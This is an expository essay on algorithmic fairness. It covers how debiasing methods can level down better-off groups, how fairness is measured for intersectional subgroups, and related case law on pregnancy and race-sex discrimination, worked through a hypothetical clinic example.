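Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use "levelling down" more broadly, to include any loss to the better-off group that isn't needed to help the worse-off group, even if the worse-off group gains. By this definition, moving 25 appointments from men to women is levelling down if the clinic could have offered 25 extra appointments instead.

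Closing the gap often leaves one group worse off, because demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates but doesn't set how high they should be, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing uncertain decisions reduces accuracy the least. Refusing a patient who has a 52% chance of being ill lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.04, and so does accepting one with a 48% chance. Accepting a patient with a 40% chance lowers it by 0.20. To close the gap only by accepting more women, the model would have to accept many who are probably healthy. It loses less accuracy by accepting a few borderline women and refusing a few borderline men.

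People whose records contain little useful information tend to get uncertain predictions. If the clinic's records contain little information about what pregnant women need, decisions about them are among those that can be changed with the least loss of accuracy. This subgroup would then tend to gain when women are the worse-off group and lose when women are the better-off group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues found the expected pattern when they ran standard examples from two fairness toolkits. They used Fairlearn on the Adult dataset to equalize acceptance rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost. Developers often report only the remaining gap, which hides these losses.

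### Similar scores, different people

Two models can have the same accuracy and fairness scores but change decisions for different people. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) showed this with five debiasing methods, including adversarial debiasing, on five tabular datasets. Where possible, they tuned the methods to similar accuracy and fairness. They measured demographic parity by dividing the lower group's acceptance rate by the higher group's, so 100% is exact parity. On the Adult dataset, this ratio was 36% for the ordinary model and between 90% and 93% for the four debiased models they list.

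Of the people whose decisions were changed by at least one method, less than 9% had them changed by every method. This figure probably overstates how much the methods disagree, because a single unusual method can shrink the overlap to almost nothing. The results of retraining the same method are more informative, and they show that who gains or loses depends partly on chance. On Adult, adversarial debiasing changed 11.6% of decisions in an average run, but only 4.2% in every one of the ten runs. On Compas, the figures were 16.5% and 1.5%.

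Krco and colleagues propose five measures, called FRAME, to show these differences. One of them, impact size, is the share of people whose decision changes. On the Adult dataset, it ranged from 8.6% for a method that sets separate thresholds for men and women to 18.9% for exponentiated gradient reduction, which repeatedly retrains a model on reweighted data.

Change direction measures whether the people whose decisions change gain or lose. On the Adult dataset, most methods aimed at demographic parity narrowed the gap mainly by taking favourable decisions away from men. Under exponentiated gradient reduction, over 37% of the changes went the wrong way, giving a favourable decision to a man or taking one from a woman. Krco and colleagues suggest that some of these changes may be side effects of keeping the model accurate.

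Decision rates show where each group ends up:

| Model on Adult | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 8.8% |
| Reject option classification | 9.3% | 8.8% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 14.5% | 14.1% |
| Learning fair representations | 17.4% | 17.9% |

Reject option classification can raise the worse-off group's rate, but here it only lowered the men's. Adversarial debiasing did help women, but about two thirds of the people in Adult are men, so roughly five men lost a favourable decision for every woman who gained one. The balance was better on Compas, where the favourable decision is a prediction that a defendant won't reoffend. Adversarial debiasing raised the rate for black defendants from 39.7% to 56.7% and lowered it for white defendants from 74.3% to 60.8%.

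The measure of affected subpopulations describes the people for whom debiasing changes the decision. Krco and colleagues compared women affected only by adversarial debiasing with women affected only by learning fair representations, a method that transforms the data before training. A linear model could distinguish the two sets with an AUC of 0.95, mainly by marital status, family relationship and education. But when they retrained the methods, different features separated the two sets. The subgroup of women that benefits from adversarial debiasing may therefore change from run to run.

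A subpopulation is neglected if a gap remains within it. Krco and colleagues divided the Adult dataset into ten age bands, following an earlier experiment by Grari and colleagues. Among people under 26, the ratio of acceptance rates stayed below 50% for every method except reject option classification, which did slightly better. This suggests that adversarial training isn't the only method that neglects some age bands. However, few people that young have high incomes, so a ratio below 50% may correspond to a gap of only about one percentage point.

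### Reordering people within a group

A model that gives each patient a score also ranks the patients. Moving the threshold changes how many of them get an appointment, but debiasing can also change their order. *Reranking Individuals* (Goethals, Favier and Calders, 2024) measures this change with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that reverse. A value of 1 means that the order stayed the same, and 0 means that the new order is unrelated to the old one.

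Adversarial debiasing on Adult scored 0.78 among women and 0.81 among men, so it reversed about 11% of pairs of women and 9% of pairs of men. On Compas, it reversed 3% to 4% of pairs within each racial group. The learning fair representations method scored 0.002 among women on Adult, about what a random ordering would score. Using a separate threshold for each group reversed no pairs.

Debiasing can make the ranking within a group more accurate or less accurate. On Adult, adversarial debiasing raised the AUC for predicting income from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. On Compas, the AUC fell slightly in both groups. In a small dataset of Portuguese students, where boys were the protected group, it fell from 0.819 to 0.757 among boys. Debiasing may not have caused all the reversals in the rankings, because two ordinary networks trained from different random starting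 points would also rank some pairs of people differently. Goethals and colleagues don't measure how many.

Changing how a model ranks women relative to each other is provably justified only if past bias affected some women more than others. If the bias lowered all women's scores but left them in the right order, the best correction is a lower threshold for women. But suppose doctors underestimated the needs of pregnant women more than those of other women. A lower threshold for all women would still leave pregnant women too far down the list, so a fair model would have to move them up. Training against an adversary that predicts sex has no particular tendency to make that correction.

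Separate thresholds have drawbacks too. The clinic would need to know each patient's sex when it makes a decision, and treating two otherwise identical patients differently because of their sex may be unlawful.

The order in which a model ranks people matters most when the number of places is fixed. With default settings on Adult, the methods that Goethals and colleagues tested accepted between 0.5% and 39.3% of people. The ordinary model accepted 24.7% and the adversarial one 16.1%. A clinic with 250 appointments would have to move the threshold until 250 patients qualified, instead of using these default rates. A patient's rank would then decide whether they got an appointment.

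### When there are many groups

Harm to one group is harder to notice when there are many groups. Four attributes with two values each define 16 combinations. If each has the same number of ill patients, and the model's true positive rate for one of them falls from 60% to 50%, the overall rate falls by only about 0.6 percentage points.

*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) points out that some fairness measures give better scores to models that cause this kind of harm. Differential fairness, for example, depends only on the ratio between the best-off and worst-off groups' results. Suppose one model has a true positive rate of 0.50 for the worst-off group and 0.60 for the best-off group, while another has rates of 0.65 and 0.95. The ratios are 1.20 and 1.46, so the first model counts as fairer, although the second serves both groups better.

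Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure called α-intersectional fairness, which also takes account of how well the model serves the worst-off group. If w is the worst-off group's result and b is the best-off group's, the model's unfairness is:

$$\alpha\,(1-w)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\left(1-\frac{1-b}{1-w}\right)$$

The score depends only on the worst-off group's result when α = 1 and only on the comparison between the groups when α = 0. The published formula omits the "1 −" before the fraction, which would make a wider gap look fairer. The corrected formula reproduces the paper's example, in which the two models tie when α is about 0.81.

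Levelling down can improve a model's score even on the corrected measure. At the recommended default of α = 0.5, the first model scores 0.35 and the second 0.60, so the model that serves both groups worse still counts as fairer. The same is true at α = 0.75, which Maheshwari and colleagues recommend when mistakes harm some groups more than others.

They tested five training methods on photographs (CelebA), tweets, and written answers that reveal people's numeracy or anxiety. Their reported unfairness scores seem to use the uncorrected fraction, so the groups' actual results are a safer guide. The table compares ordinary training with adversarial training. A higher true positive rate (TPR) and a lower false positive rate (FPR) are better.

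| Dataset | TPR, best-off group | TPR, worst-off group | FPR, best-off group | FPR, worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 84% → 84% | 45% → 46% | 8% → 7% | 36% → 32% |
| Tweets | 96% → 97% | 77% → 81% | 18% → 18% | 47% → 46% |
| Numeracy | 87% → 81% | 61% → 55% | 22% → 14% | 50% → 38% |
| Anxiety | 77% → 82% | 47% → 51% | 27% → 28% | 50% → 53% |

The worst-off group did better with the adversary in six of the eight comparisons, although several of the changes are smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest warning comes from the numeracy data, where the true positive rate fell by 6 points for both the best-off and the worst-off group. But balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on positive and negative cases, rose from 68% to 70%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have seen an improvement.

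Debiasing also helped the worst-off group less as the number of attributes grew. On CelebA, the best method beat ordinary training by 26 points for this group with one attribute, but by only 3 points with four. With four attributes, only the adversarial method still did better than ordinary training. Maheshwari and colleagues blame the decline on having fewer training examples for each group. Their baseline was strong because ordinary training could also use data resampled to include equal numbers from every group.

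### Does the worse-off group gain anything?

*Software Fairness Dilemma* reports that in tabular data, debiasing usually helps the worse-off group at the better-off group's expense. The study tested eight methods on 32 tasks, each with a single protected attribute, for 256 combinations. The worse-off group's acceptance rate rose significantly in 64.1% of these combinations and fell in 3.1%. The better-off group's rate fell in 52.0% and rose in 7.4%.

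Under adversarial debiasing, the better-off group lost more than the worse-off group gained, although the study calls this pattern zero-sum. The better-off group's acceptance rate fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points, while the worse-off group's rose by only 0.6. The changes in true positive rates were closer in size, with a loss of 4.9 points and a gain of 4.3.

Adversarial debiasing was also less reliable than the other methods. It accounted for four of the eight cases in which the worse-off group's acceptance rate fell significantly. In 12 tasks with two protected attributes, it raised the acceptance rate of the least privileged subgroup, such as black women, four times and lowered it three times. The other six methods tested on these tasks raised that rate in 53 of 72 cases and lowered it in one. For these subgroups, the choice of method may therefore matter more than the decision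 to debias.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* contrasts its findings on tabular data with earlier studies of images and text, in which debiasing often made groups worse off without helping anyone. A study of image models by Zietlow and colleagues offers a possible explanation. Large image models can fit their training data almost perfectly, so they may satisfy a fairness constraint during training but not on new images. The tabular models still made errors on 9% of their training data, and debiasing affected each group similarly in training and testing.

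This explanation fits the experiments by Maheshwari and colleagues less well, because they trained only a small network on top of a fixed image or text encoder. Part of the contrast comes from their definition of levelling down, which covers any method that leaves either the best-off or the worst-off group doing worse than under ordinary training. A transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off would therefore count too. In their results, the adversary usually helped the worst-off group a little. Levelling down in the strict sense also occurs in tabular data, as it did with reject option classification on Adult. The type of data probably matters less than the two headline findings suggest.

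### When is levelling down acceptable?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that levelling down is usually a defect. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more future cases among black patients than among white patients. Its developers can find more of these cases by classifying more borderline black patients as high risk, until doing so would cause too many false alarms. They could then close the remaining gap by reclassifying some high-risk white patients as low risk, but those patients would go without follow-up care and no black patient would benefit. This sacrifice is unnecessary, because diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't prevent another from being diagnosed correctly.

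Someone who values equality for its own sake could reply that the result is at least better in one respect. Critics answer with what philosophers call the levelling-down objection, that an outcome can't be better if it is better for nobody. Most egalitarians also value people's welfare, so they can oppose the sacrifice without giving up their belief in equality.

Courts have faced the same problem. In the American case *Cazares v. Barber*, a student sued after her school kept her out of the National Honor Society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She won, and the school district responded by leaving the programme. This treated all students equally, but it denied her the benefit she had sued for and took it away from everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that such responses can also stigmatize a group, as when the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed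 its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. The comparison is weaker for a model because training has no motive, but a developer who knows about the losses and deploys the model anyway has chosen to accept them.

The case for accepting losses is stronger when favourable decisions are scarce. If the clinic has only 450 appointments, it can't give women 25 more without taking 25 from men. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept losses like this when the losses remove an unjustified advantage. Their example is college sport, where few colleges could afford to fund every team as generously as the most prestigious men's teams. But scarcity only justifies moving appointments from men to women, not cutting the men's number to 200 and leaving 50 unused.

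A lower acceptance rate may also do little harm. If the 50 men who lose an appointment are all healthy, they miss only an unnecessary visit, and unnecessary treatment can be harmful. The clinic can't tell from acceptance rates alone whether the men were harmed, so it would need to check how many of them were ill.

Where appointments aren't scarce, developers may be able to avoid most of the loss. *Software Fairness Dilemma* tested this with MirrorFair, a method that combines models trained on the original data and on an altered copy. Applying it only to the worse-off group left the better-off group's decisions unchanged. Accuracy was about the same as when it was applied to everyone, and the overall acceptance rate was one percentage point higher, or about 10 more appointments in a town of 1,000. But the gap in acceptance rates was significantly wider in 16 of 32 tasks, so a developer who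 judged the models by that gap alone would often have chosen the version that took more from the better-off group.

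## Which subgroups have a claim to equal treatment?

The people an imperfect model gets wrong form a subgroup with an error rate of 100%. If the clinic's model makes the wrong decision about 100 of the town's 1,000 people, the error rate is 100% for those 100 and zero for the other 900. Kearns and colleagues conclude that nobody can demand statistical fairness for every possible subgroup, since only a perfect model could provide it. A developer who wants to protect people within a group therefore has to choose which subgroups to compare.

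Ruling out subgroups defined by the model's own mistakes still leaves far too many. For example, patients whose record number ends in 7 are a subgroup. If the model happened to accept fewer of them, an ill patient it refused could complain about the mistake, but could hardly claim discrimination based on that digit.

### What could support a claim

Legal protection is the easiest test to apply, because the lists of protected characteristics are public and developers have to follow them anyway. But the lists change, even when the people affected do not. Congress reversed American law on pregnancy discrimination at work in 1978, for example, although pregnant workers were no different from the year before. A subgroup's current legal status therefore doesn't establish whether it should be protected.

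A history of disadvantage helps explain why these lists include race and sex but not record numbers. If people have lost jobs or medical care because of a trait, the records a model learns from probably reflect that, and a new loss adds to the old ones. However, a model can also disadvantage a group with no such history. Suppose the clinic's patients come from two hospitals, and one hospital's software leaves out a blood test that the model relies on. Patients from that hospital may get fewer appointments even though nobody has discriminated against them.

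Relevance to the decision covers this case, since the missing test affects how well the model can judge a patient. It also covers pregnancy when the clinic is choosing a drug or booking urgent appointments. But relevance also changes what equal treatment means. In the earlier example, half of pregnant patients and 10% of everyone else needed an urgent appointment. If the clinic gave appointments to 10.8% of each subgroup, the overall rate of need, at most 216 of the 1,000 pregnant patients who needed one would get it. Pregnant patients have a claim to have their needs met as often as other patients' needs, which requires giving them appointments at a much higher rate. In hiring, by contrast, the claim usually rests on pregnancy having little to do with whether someone can do the job.

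Size is a more doubtful test. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, note that a leading definition of subgroup fairness multiplies each subgroup's gap by its share of the population, so it may not protect small subgroups. In the 50/52/2 example, the 48-point gap between pregnant women and the whole population would count as less than one point. But a pregnant woman's need for a safe drug doesn't depend on how many other women in the town are pregnant. Size still matters for measurement, and a large subgroup contains more people who could be harmed.

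Ignoring subgroups because they are small can also leave discrimination against them undetected. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) gives indigenous and transgender people as examples of minorities too sparse in the data for discrimination against them to show up easily. Developers then leave them out of the training data or merge them with other minorities into one "protected" category, whose average hides their results.

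The last candidate is the harm itself. Some fairness measures, based on the work of the political philosopher John Rawls, rate a model by how it treats the worst-off subgroup. Unlike the other tests, this one accounts for how serious the harm is, so a dangerous prescription matters more than a missed advertisement. Used alone, it has the original difficulty, because the worst-off subgroup is always the set of people the model got wrong. The harm must also fall on a group that someone could describe without looking at the model's decisions.

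Pregnant women meet every test except size. The patients with the missing blood test have no legal protection and no history of disadvantage, but they probably have a claim too, because the cause of their harm can be identified and the clinic could fix it. People whose record number ends in 7 have no claim, unless the digit turns out to indicate something else, such as the ward that registered them.

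### "Pregnant women and nonpregnant persons"

Courts have had to decide whether harm to pregnant women counts as harm to women. In *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California insurance scheme that paid employees who were temporarily unable to work. The scheme covered most illnesses and injuries but not normal pregnancy and childbirth. Jacqueline Jaramillo, who had lost work because of a normal pregnancy, argued that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

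The Court ruled against her six to three. In a now notorious footnote, it reasoned that the scheme divided people into "pregnant women and nonpregnant persons". Everyone in the first group is a woman, but the second includes both sexes, so women shared in the savings from the exclusion. The Court therefore treated pregnancy as a physical condition that the state could exclude on any reasonable basis, unless the exclusion was a pretext for discriminating against one sex.

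The reasonable basis for excluding normal pregnancy was cost. California estimated that covering it would raise benefit payments by at least a third, while the women's lawyers put the increase at 12%. The trial court had found that even the state's figure was affordable if workers contributed about 0.36% more of their wages and the maximum annual contribution rose to about 119 dollars. The Supreme Court replied that the constitution didn't require California to raise contributions to pay for the coverage.

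According to another footnote, women paid in about 28% of the fund and received about 38% of the benefits. By that measure women as a group benefited from the scheme, but this did not help the women who were pregnant. In the clinic's 50/52/2 model, gains for most women likewise offset the loss to a few.

Two years later, in *General Electric Co. v. Gilbert* (1976), the Supreme Court extended this reasoning to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by employers. General Electric's sickness plan also left out pregnancy, but it still cost an average of $82.57 per insured woman in 1970, compared with $45.76 per insured man. The Court found no proof that the plan was worth more to men than to women, so it found no discriminatory effect.

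Justice Brennan, dissenting, objected that an employer could list every ailment, strike out those that mainly affect women, and still pass this test, because the plan would cover the same conditions for both sexes even if it included prostate operations and excluded breast cancer. The majority could answer that such a list would be an obvious pretext. But Brennan noted that the trial court had found a discriminatory attitude behind General Electric's policy, and that the plan covered sports injuries and cosmetic surgery, so the company was not simply excluding conditions that people choose.

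Justice Stevens disputed the comparison. He argued that insurance covers future risks, so the plan distinguished people who might become pregnant from people who could not. On that view, the relevant group is most of the women in the workforce rather than a small subgroup. The argument is weaker for the clinic, because its model makes decisions about patients who are already pregnant.

Everyone in both cases agreed that pregnant workers received less and disputed only whether to call it sex discrimination, so more data would not have settled either case. An adversary given the whole representation uses pregnancy as information about sex, contrary to the view of the Court's majority. Pregnant women can lose out under both approaches, because the Court let an insurer single them out and the adversary makes a model less likely to recognise them.

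### How the law changed

In response, the U.S. Congress passed the *Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978*, which amended Title VII so that discrimination "because of sex" includes discrimination because of pregnancy, childbirth or related medical conditions. In a later case, the Supreme Court described the Act as Congress's decision to overrule *Gilbert*.

The act also specifies the comparison group, requiring employers to treat pregnant workers the same as other workers who are similar in their ability or inability to work. Ability to work therefore acts as what Xu and colleagues call a "fair variable". Applied by analogy to the clinic, the rule would mean comparing pregnant women with other patients who are equally ill. The act covers only employment, so a pregnant patient would need to rely on another law.

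*Geduldig* also remains law, because Congress can't overrule a constitutional decision by ordinary statute. An American employer and an American state can therefore face different rules for the same exclusion. Siegel (2020) argues in *The Pregnant Citizen, from Suffrage to the Present* that the Supreme Court has since limited the decision and now examines laws on pregnancy more strictly. But in *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, the Court quoted the 1974 footnote with approval. *Pregnancy Classifications are Sex-Based Classifications*, an article in a New York University law journal, reads this as a sign that the current majority interprets *Geduldig* broadly, and calls for the Court to overrule it.

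European Union law protects pregnant women more directly. In the *Dekker* case of 1990, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even if no man applied for the job. A Dutch training centre had turned down the candidate its hiring committee thought most suitable, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover her leave. The court held that this financial loss was no defence. A 2006 directive now defines less favourable treatment of a woman related to pregnancy or maternity leave as discrimination. European courts therefore do not have to compare pregnant women with a matching group of men, a comparison that fails for any subgroup found in only one sex.

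### Black women at General Motors

Pregnant women had trouble because courts didn't see their treatment as a matter of sex. For five black women who sued General Motors in the 1970s, the problem was that their claim concerned both sex and race.

According to the Eighth Circuit's appeal decision in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), the company's St. Louis plant employed one black woman, a janitor, before 1970. By late 1973 it employed 155 black women out of about 8,500 workers, in a city region where black women were nearly 22% of the population. In January 1974 the company laid off a quarter of the workforce, starting with the most recent hires. Every black woman in production lost her job except the janitor.

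The trial court had refused to hear a claim on behalf of black women as a distinct group. It held that the women could sue over race or over sex "but not a combination of both". It sent the race claim to be joined to another case and found no sex discrimination, partly because General Motors had hired women for years. The women hired early were white and worked in the department that made seats and upholstery, which employed no black women.

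*Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989), which gave intersectionality its name, centres its argument on this case. In Crenshaw's reading, the court let white women's experience define sex discrimination and black men's experience define race discrimination, so black women were protected only as far as their treatment matched that of one group or the other. She compares discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injured woman may have been hit from one direction or several, and it would be absurd to withhold an ambulance until somebody had identified the driver.

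The court in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters* made the opposite mistake. It refused to let a black woman use statistics on all women at her company because she had complained only of discrimination against black women. That left her with figures for black women alone, and the court would not infer discrimination from those because promoting just two black women would have brought their share of supervisors up to the expected level. Crenshaw says that some courts rejected black women's claims for being too much like other women's, while other courts rejected them for being too different.

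The trial court's position did not become the general rule. The Eighth Circuit said it did not fully agree with the trial court's reasoning, though it upheld part of the result on other grounds after two new Supreme Court decisions. Crenshaw cites a 1980 case in which another appeals court held that Title VII does protect black women. She objects that such rulings still treat white women's claims as the standard and black women's as a special variety.

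### Would equal rates have been enough?

Computer scientists have mostly translated Crenshaw's argument into a statistical requirement that outcomes be similar for every combination of protected attributes. Whether this captures her point is disputed. Crenshaw wrote that the exclusion of black women could not be solved "simply by including Black women within an already established analytical structure". Adding a row for black women to a table of acceptance rates seems to do just that. The table shows which groups are accepted less often but not why, and a developer can equalise the rates without addressing the cause.

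The General Motors case supports this criticism. The layoff rule did not mention race or sex, but it harmed black women because the company had hired almost none of them until 1973. A fair-looking hiring rate in that year would not have protected them from the layoffs a few months later. Examining each decision separately would have missed how the company's hiring and its layoff rule combined to harm them.

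But the same case also supports using the table. A comparison of layoff rates would have shown that a quarter of all workers and nearly all black women lost their jobs. The trial court was wrong to refuse to look at the row for black women. Equal rates may be a poor account of what intersectionality means, but checking for them can still help people notice that something is wrong.

A gap for a combination of attributes doesn't prove that the combination causes it, either. Ghosh and colleagues report results for a model that predicts whether law graduates pass the bar exam. The table shows the share of people who passed but were predicted to fail.

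| Wrongly predicted to fail | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| All races | 0.6% | 1.7% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Black | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Hispanic | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| White | 0.4% | 1.5% |

A check by sex alone shows no disadvantage for women, yet the model makes this mistake more than twice as often for black women as for white men. Ghosh and colleagues rightly present this as a reason to check combinations of attributes. However, the mistake is even more common for black men, and a check by race alone would have revealed a problem, since the rate is 2.6% for non-white graduates and 1.0% for white ones. Most of the harm to black women here seems to come from how the model treats black graduates in general. General Motors, by contrast, had hired white women and black men but almost no black women.

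Crenshaw's account allows for both patterns. She argues that black women sometimes face the same discrimination as white women or as black men, sometimes both together, and sometimes a kind that neither group experiences. A fairness check that compares every combination of attributes can detect all of these, but working out which one occurred and how to correct it requires knowing how the decisions were made.

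### Does the list ever end?

The trial judge in *DeGraffenreid* worried that recognising black women as a protected class would open "Pandora's box", with new classes multiplying by "permutation and combination". The number of possible classes does grow quickly. Ten characteristics with two values each produce 1,024 full combinations, more than the number of people in the town. Most combinations would be empty or contain a single person, whose acceptance rate can only be 0% or 100%.

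The philosopher Youjin Kong turned this into a dilemma for intersectional fairness in machine learning. Either developers keep splitting groups until only individuals are left, or they stop somewhere and choose which subgroups to protect. Gohar and Cheng present the second half of the objection as a warning that developers repeat the gerrymandering they set out to prevent if they stop at whichever subgroups their methods can check efficiently. Computational limits constrain what developers can check, but they have no bearing on which subgroups deserve protection.

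One reply is that courts rule only on the claims people bring, and each claimant still has to show harm, so a court never has to list every combination. Five black women sued General Motors, and whether they were right did not depend on how many other subgroups might have sued. Crenshaw adds that courts did not raise the same objection when white men claimed reverse discrimination, although being white and male is also a combination. A white man could not have proved his case on race alone if white women were doing well, or on sex alone if black men were doing well.

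This is a better answer to the judge than to Kong. The women at General Motors knew who had lost their jobs, but patients refused by the clinic's model see only their own refusals. A pregnant woman can't know that 98% of other pregnant patients were refused too. If the people harmed can't bring a claim, someone has to choose in advance which subgroups to check.

The choice of subgroups need not be arbitrary, however. A developer can give reasons for including pregnancy and leaving out the last digit of a record number, and other people can challenge those reasons. Gohar and Cheng recommend involving the people affected in designing the definitions instead of relying on computational methods alone. That would not produce a final list, and it might well favour the best-organised subgroups. But an open list with stated reasons seems better than adding subgroups indefinitely or naming none. Even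 a good list is a simplification, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, because fixed categories fit people of mixed race badly and age has to be divided into bands.

### Rules for automated decisions

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish the results of an independent bias audit. The city's rules require the auditor to divide each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category, first for sex, then for race or ethnicity, and then for the two combined. A tool that accepted only black men and white women would score a perfect 1 on both of the separate comparisons and 0 on the combined one.

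The law does not set a minimum ratio, although American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. It also doesn't require a comparison for pregnancy, age or disability. An auditor may leave a category out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, provided the published summary explains why and gives the category's numbers. Black women were 1.8% of the workforce at the St. Louis plant in late 1973, so an auditor working with data in the same proportions could have left them out.

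Such an audit could include pregnancy only if somebody recorded it. The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, forbids the use of data on health, including pregnancy, or racial origin unless a specific exception applies. Sex does not have this protection. An auditor in Europe can therefore compare men with women fairly easily, but needs a further legal justification to compare black women with white women, or pregnant women with other women. Gohar and Cheng name privacy law as one reason researchers look for methods that work without protected attributes.

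These restrictions are meant to protect the same people. A hospital usually knows which of its patients are pregnant and has a medical reason to record it. An employer screening job applicants usually doesn't know, and if it asked in order to check its model for bias, it could also use the answers to reject pregnant applicants.

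## How can fairness to every subgroup be defined and checked?

A clinic that records pregnancy can compare how often its model accepts pregnant women with how often it accepts everyone else. Checking every subgroup is harder because ten yes-or-no characteristics already produce tens of thousands of subgroups, and some will have unusual acceptance rates by chance. The clinic therefore needs a rule for how large a gap counts as unfair and a way to find the worst gap.

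### Weighting each gap by size

Kearns and colleagues start from a family of subgroups, such as every combination of sex, race and pregnancy. For each subgroup g, they multiply its share of the population by the distance between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. A model satisfies their definition of subgroup fairness if this product never exceeds a chosen limit, γ (gamma):

$$P(g)\;\times\;\bigl|\,P(\text{accept}\mid g)-P(\text{accept})\,\bigr|\;\le\;\gamma\qquad\text{for every } g \text{ in the family}$$

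In the 50/52/2 example, pregnant women are 2% of the city's people and their acceptance rate is 48 points below average, so the product is 0.02 × 0.48 = 0.0096. At γ = 0.01 the model passes, although it refuses 98% of pregnant women.

Multiplying the product by the population gives a subgroup's shortfall in appointments, here 960. A γ of 0.01 therefore allows a shortfall of 1,000 appointments in any subgroup, whatever its size. For all 50,000 women, that would be a gap of 2 percentage points. For the 2,000 pregnant women, it would be every appointment they could expect at the average rate, so no allocation of appointments to them could break the limit.

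A developer could choose a smaller γ. At 0.001, the rate would have to be within 5 points of the average for pregnant women and within 0.2 points for women as a whole. Chance alone produces differences of about 0.2 points, even in a test on all 100,000 people.

Kearns and colleagues include size because a moderately large sample is enough to estimate the product accurately for a huge number of subgroups at once, but not the acceptance rate inside each tiny one. They also define versions for error rates, which count only subgroup members with a given true outcome, such as being ill. In the earlier example where equalized odds held exactly, the model gave appointments to 90% of ill people but only 42% of ill pregnant women. If half of every subgroup is ill, ill pregnant women are 1% of the population and the product is only 0.0048.

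Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, show how much this weighting can discount harm to a minority. In their example, a model accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority shrinks from half the population to 2%, the product falls from 0.175 to 0.014, although its members are still accepted at the same rate. Foulds and colleagues also found that checking smaller groups could make unfairness look smaller. On Compas, the worst product was 0.066 for sex alone and 0.060 for combinations of race and sex. An auditor can avoid this second problem by also checking the broad groups, but the discount for small groups is part of the definition.

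### Comparing the best-treated and worst-treated groups

Foulds and colleagues propose differential fairness instead, which ignores size. It limits the ratio between any two subgroups' chances of receiving the same decision:

$$e^{-\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{P(\text{decision}\mid g)}{P(\text{decision}\mid g')}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}$$

The model's score is the smallest ε (epsilon) that works for every pair of subgroups and every decision, and zero means perfect equality. In the city, other women are 26 times as likely as pregnant women to get an appointment, so ε = ln(0.52/0.02), or about 3.26. The American four-fifths rule, which sets a warning threshold of 0.8, corresponds to an ε of only 0.22. The city's ε would be the same whether pregnant women were 0.4% of women or 40%.

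Checking the smallest groups also covers the larger ones. A broad group's acceptance rate is an average of its parts' rates, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. If every combination of sex, race and nationality meets a given ε, then each attribute alone meets it too. But an ε that holds for each attribute alone may fail for their combinations. On Adult, Foulds and colleagues measured an ε of 1.03 for sex alone and 1.98 for the three attributes combined, which correspond to ratios between group rates of about 2.8 and 7.2.

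The weakness of differential fairness is its sensitivity to small counts. Suppose the model in the town of 1,000 accepts none of the 20 pregnant women and 250 of the 480 other women. The ratio between their acceptance rates is then infinite. Foulds and colleagues deal with this by adding a small number of imaginary acceptances and refusals to every subgroup. With one of each, ε is 2.44, and with a tenth of each, it is 4.66. A small subgroup's score can therefore depend as much on the number added as on the model. Foulds and colleagues intend the measure for about 4 to 32 groups, where there is often enough data for each.

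Ghosh and colleagues use a simpler worst-case comparison. They calculate any chosen measure for every subgroup and divide the lowest value by the highest. For acceptance rates in the city, this gives 0.02/0.52, or about 0.038. Differential fairness makes the same comparison on a different scale. Gohar and Cheng note that sparse data is also a problem for this method when it covers many combinations.

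The same model can look fair or unfair depending on the measure. In Ghosh and colleagues' bar exam example, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.2% of Asian women, the lowest rate of any group, and 6.5% of black men, the highest. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.037, which looks very unfair. But the model correctly predicted success for 99.8% and 93.5% of the same groups, a ratio of 0.94, which is well above four-fifths, even though the difference between the groups is about 6 people in 100 by either measure.

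Comparing acceptance rates also counts a gap as unfair when it comes from a difference in need. Foulds and colleagues therefore offer a version that compares subgroups only among people with the same value of a legitimate factor, similar to the "fair variables" of Xu and colleagues. For the clinic, that factor could be how ill a patient is.

### Accurate scores for every subgroup

Multicalibration takes need into account by comparing the model's scores with what actually happened. A model is calibrated if, among people to whom it gives a 30% chance of illness, about 30% are ill. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, require this inside every subgroup S in a large family, for every score v, to within a small error α:

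$$\bigl|\,P(\text{ill}\mid S,\ \text{score}=v)-v\,\bigr|\;\le\;\alpha$$

In the earlier example, half of pregnant patients and 10% of everyone else need an urgent appointment. A model that gives every patient a score of 10.8% is calibrated overall, but its score is 39 points too low for pregnant patients. Raising their score to 50% makes the model calibrated for them as a group.

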